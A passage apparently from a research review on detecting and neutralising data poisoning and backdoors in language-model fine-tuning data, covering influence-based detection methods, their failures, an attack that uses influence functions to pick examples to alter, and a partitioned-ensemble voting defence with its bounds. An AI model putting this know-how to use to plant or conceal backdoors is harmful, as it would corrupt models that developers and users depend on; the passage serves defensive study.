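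Poisoned samples can be identified very precisely when the search starts from a prompt that sets off the backdoor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sampled 5,000 instructions with replies, inserted a trigger token into 5% of them and changed the sentiment of those replies. Given such a prompt, its method, RepT, identified the poisoned samples with almost 100% precision. Methods based only on gradients did poorly, which the paper attributes to the close similarity between clean and poisoned samples. The experiment used short replies, not long reasoning traces.

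To find poisoned samples by their influence on the model, the defender must also measure influence on the right behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) removed the samples that various methods ranked highest and then retrained the model. Gradient similarity, with four different measures of the model's response, found between 11% and 22% of the poison, compared with 10.5% for random removal. The backdoor still succeeded about 80% of the time after retraining. Similarity of internal representations found 49% on average, but this varied widely between runs. The paper concludes that an influence estimate matches what the attacker planted only if it measures influence on the triggered, harmful behaviour. A defender who has not yet seen that behaviour would have to guess it.

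The estimates themselves are also in doubt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly matched the real effect of removing or reweighting samples. It also describes an attack that uses the same tool, influence functions, to choose which training examples to alter.

Retraining without the suspected samples is a better check, and it may work even if the scores for individual samples are poor. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine text with other media, compares the retrained model with one trained without any of the poison. Its researchers found that the filter's features could select a group of samples whose removal disrupted the attack, although no single feature reliably ranked samples by influence for every attack. To limit the computation needed for per-sample gradients, they used at most 512 clean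 and 512 poisoned samples per attack.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) also describes computation as the main barrier for large models. *SCOUT* (2025) needs much less computation, adding 19 to 32% to the time of one fine-tuning run. It trains a temporary classifier and measures how strongly each word pushes samples towards a target class. This works when the trigger is made of words and the data has class labels, but reasoning traces may have neither word triggers nor class labels.

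### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

Because detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues call for methods that neutralise a backdoor without locating it. One such method for poisoned data is an ensemble by Levine and Feizi, which Khaddaj and colleagues discuss. The defender splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. If the rule for splitting looks at each sample on its own, an added sample can affect only one part. With m poisoned samples, an attacker therefore controls at most m votes. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the poison cannot have changed the result as long as

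a − b > 2m

because each corrupted model can take at most one vote from the true winner and give it to a rival.

Suppose a defender splits 114,000 traces into 114 parts of 1,000 and fine-tunes one model on each. Fine-tuning on 1,000 traces can be useful, as it improved the student models of Chaudhari and colleagues. If an attacker has added 10 poisoned traces, any answer on which at least 68 of the 114 models agree is safe. With 50 poisoned traces, 108 models would have to agree. With 250, the method guarantees nothing, because the attacker may control every model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned traces, which can't be obtained from the vote.

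According to Khaddaj and colleagues, obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy considerably, and it covers only small amounts of poison. Accuracy falls partly because it often depends on features that occur in only a few examples, and splitting the data leaves most parts without them. If a dataset had ten traces on salt solutions, about 104 of the 114 models would be trained without any of those traces.

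Voting also requires comparing answers, which is easy for the concentration of a salt solution but difficult for an essay or a list of recommended books. In those cases, disagreement between models may be more useful than the vote. If 8 of the 114 models recommend a textbook that the others never mention, the defender can search the 8,000 traces behind those models instead of all 114,000. Manoj and Blum formalize this connection by proving that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned examples.

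An ensemble does not help against poison spread throughout the dataset. If every sample carries a slight preference, as in *Phantom Transfer*, all the models may acquire it, and their agreement would then look like a sign of safety.
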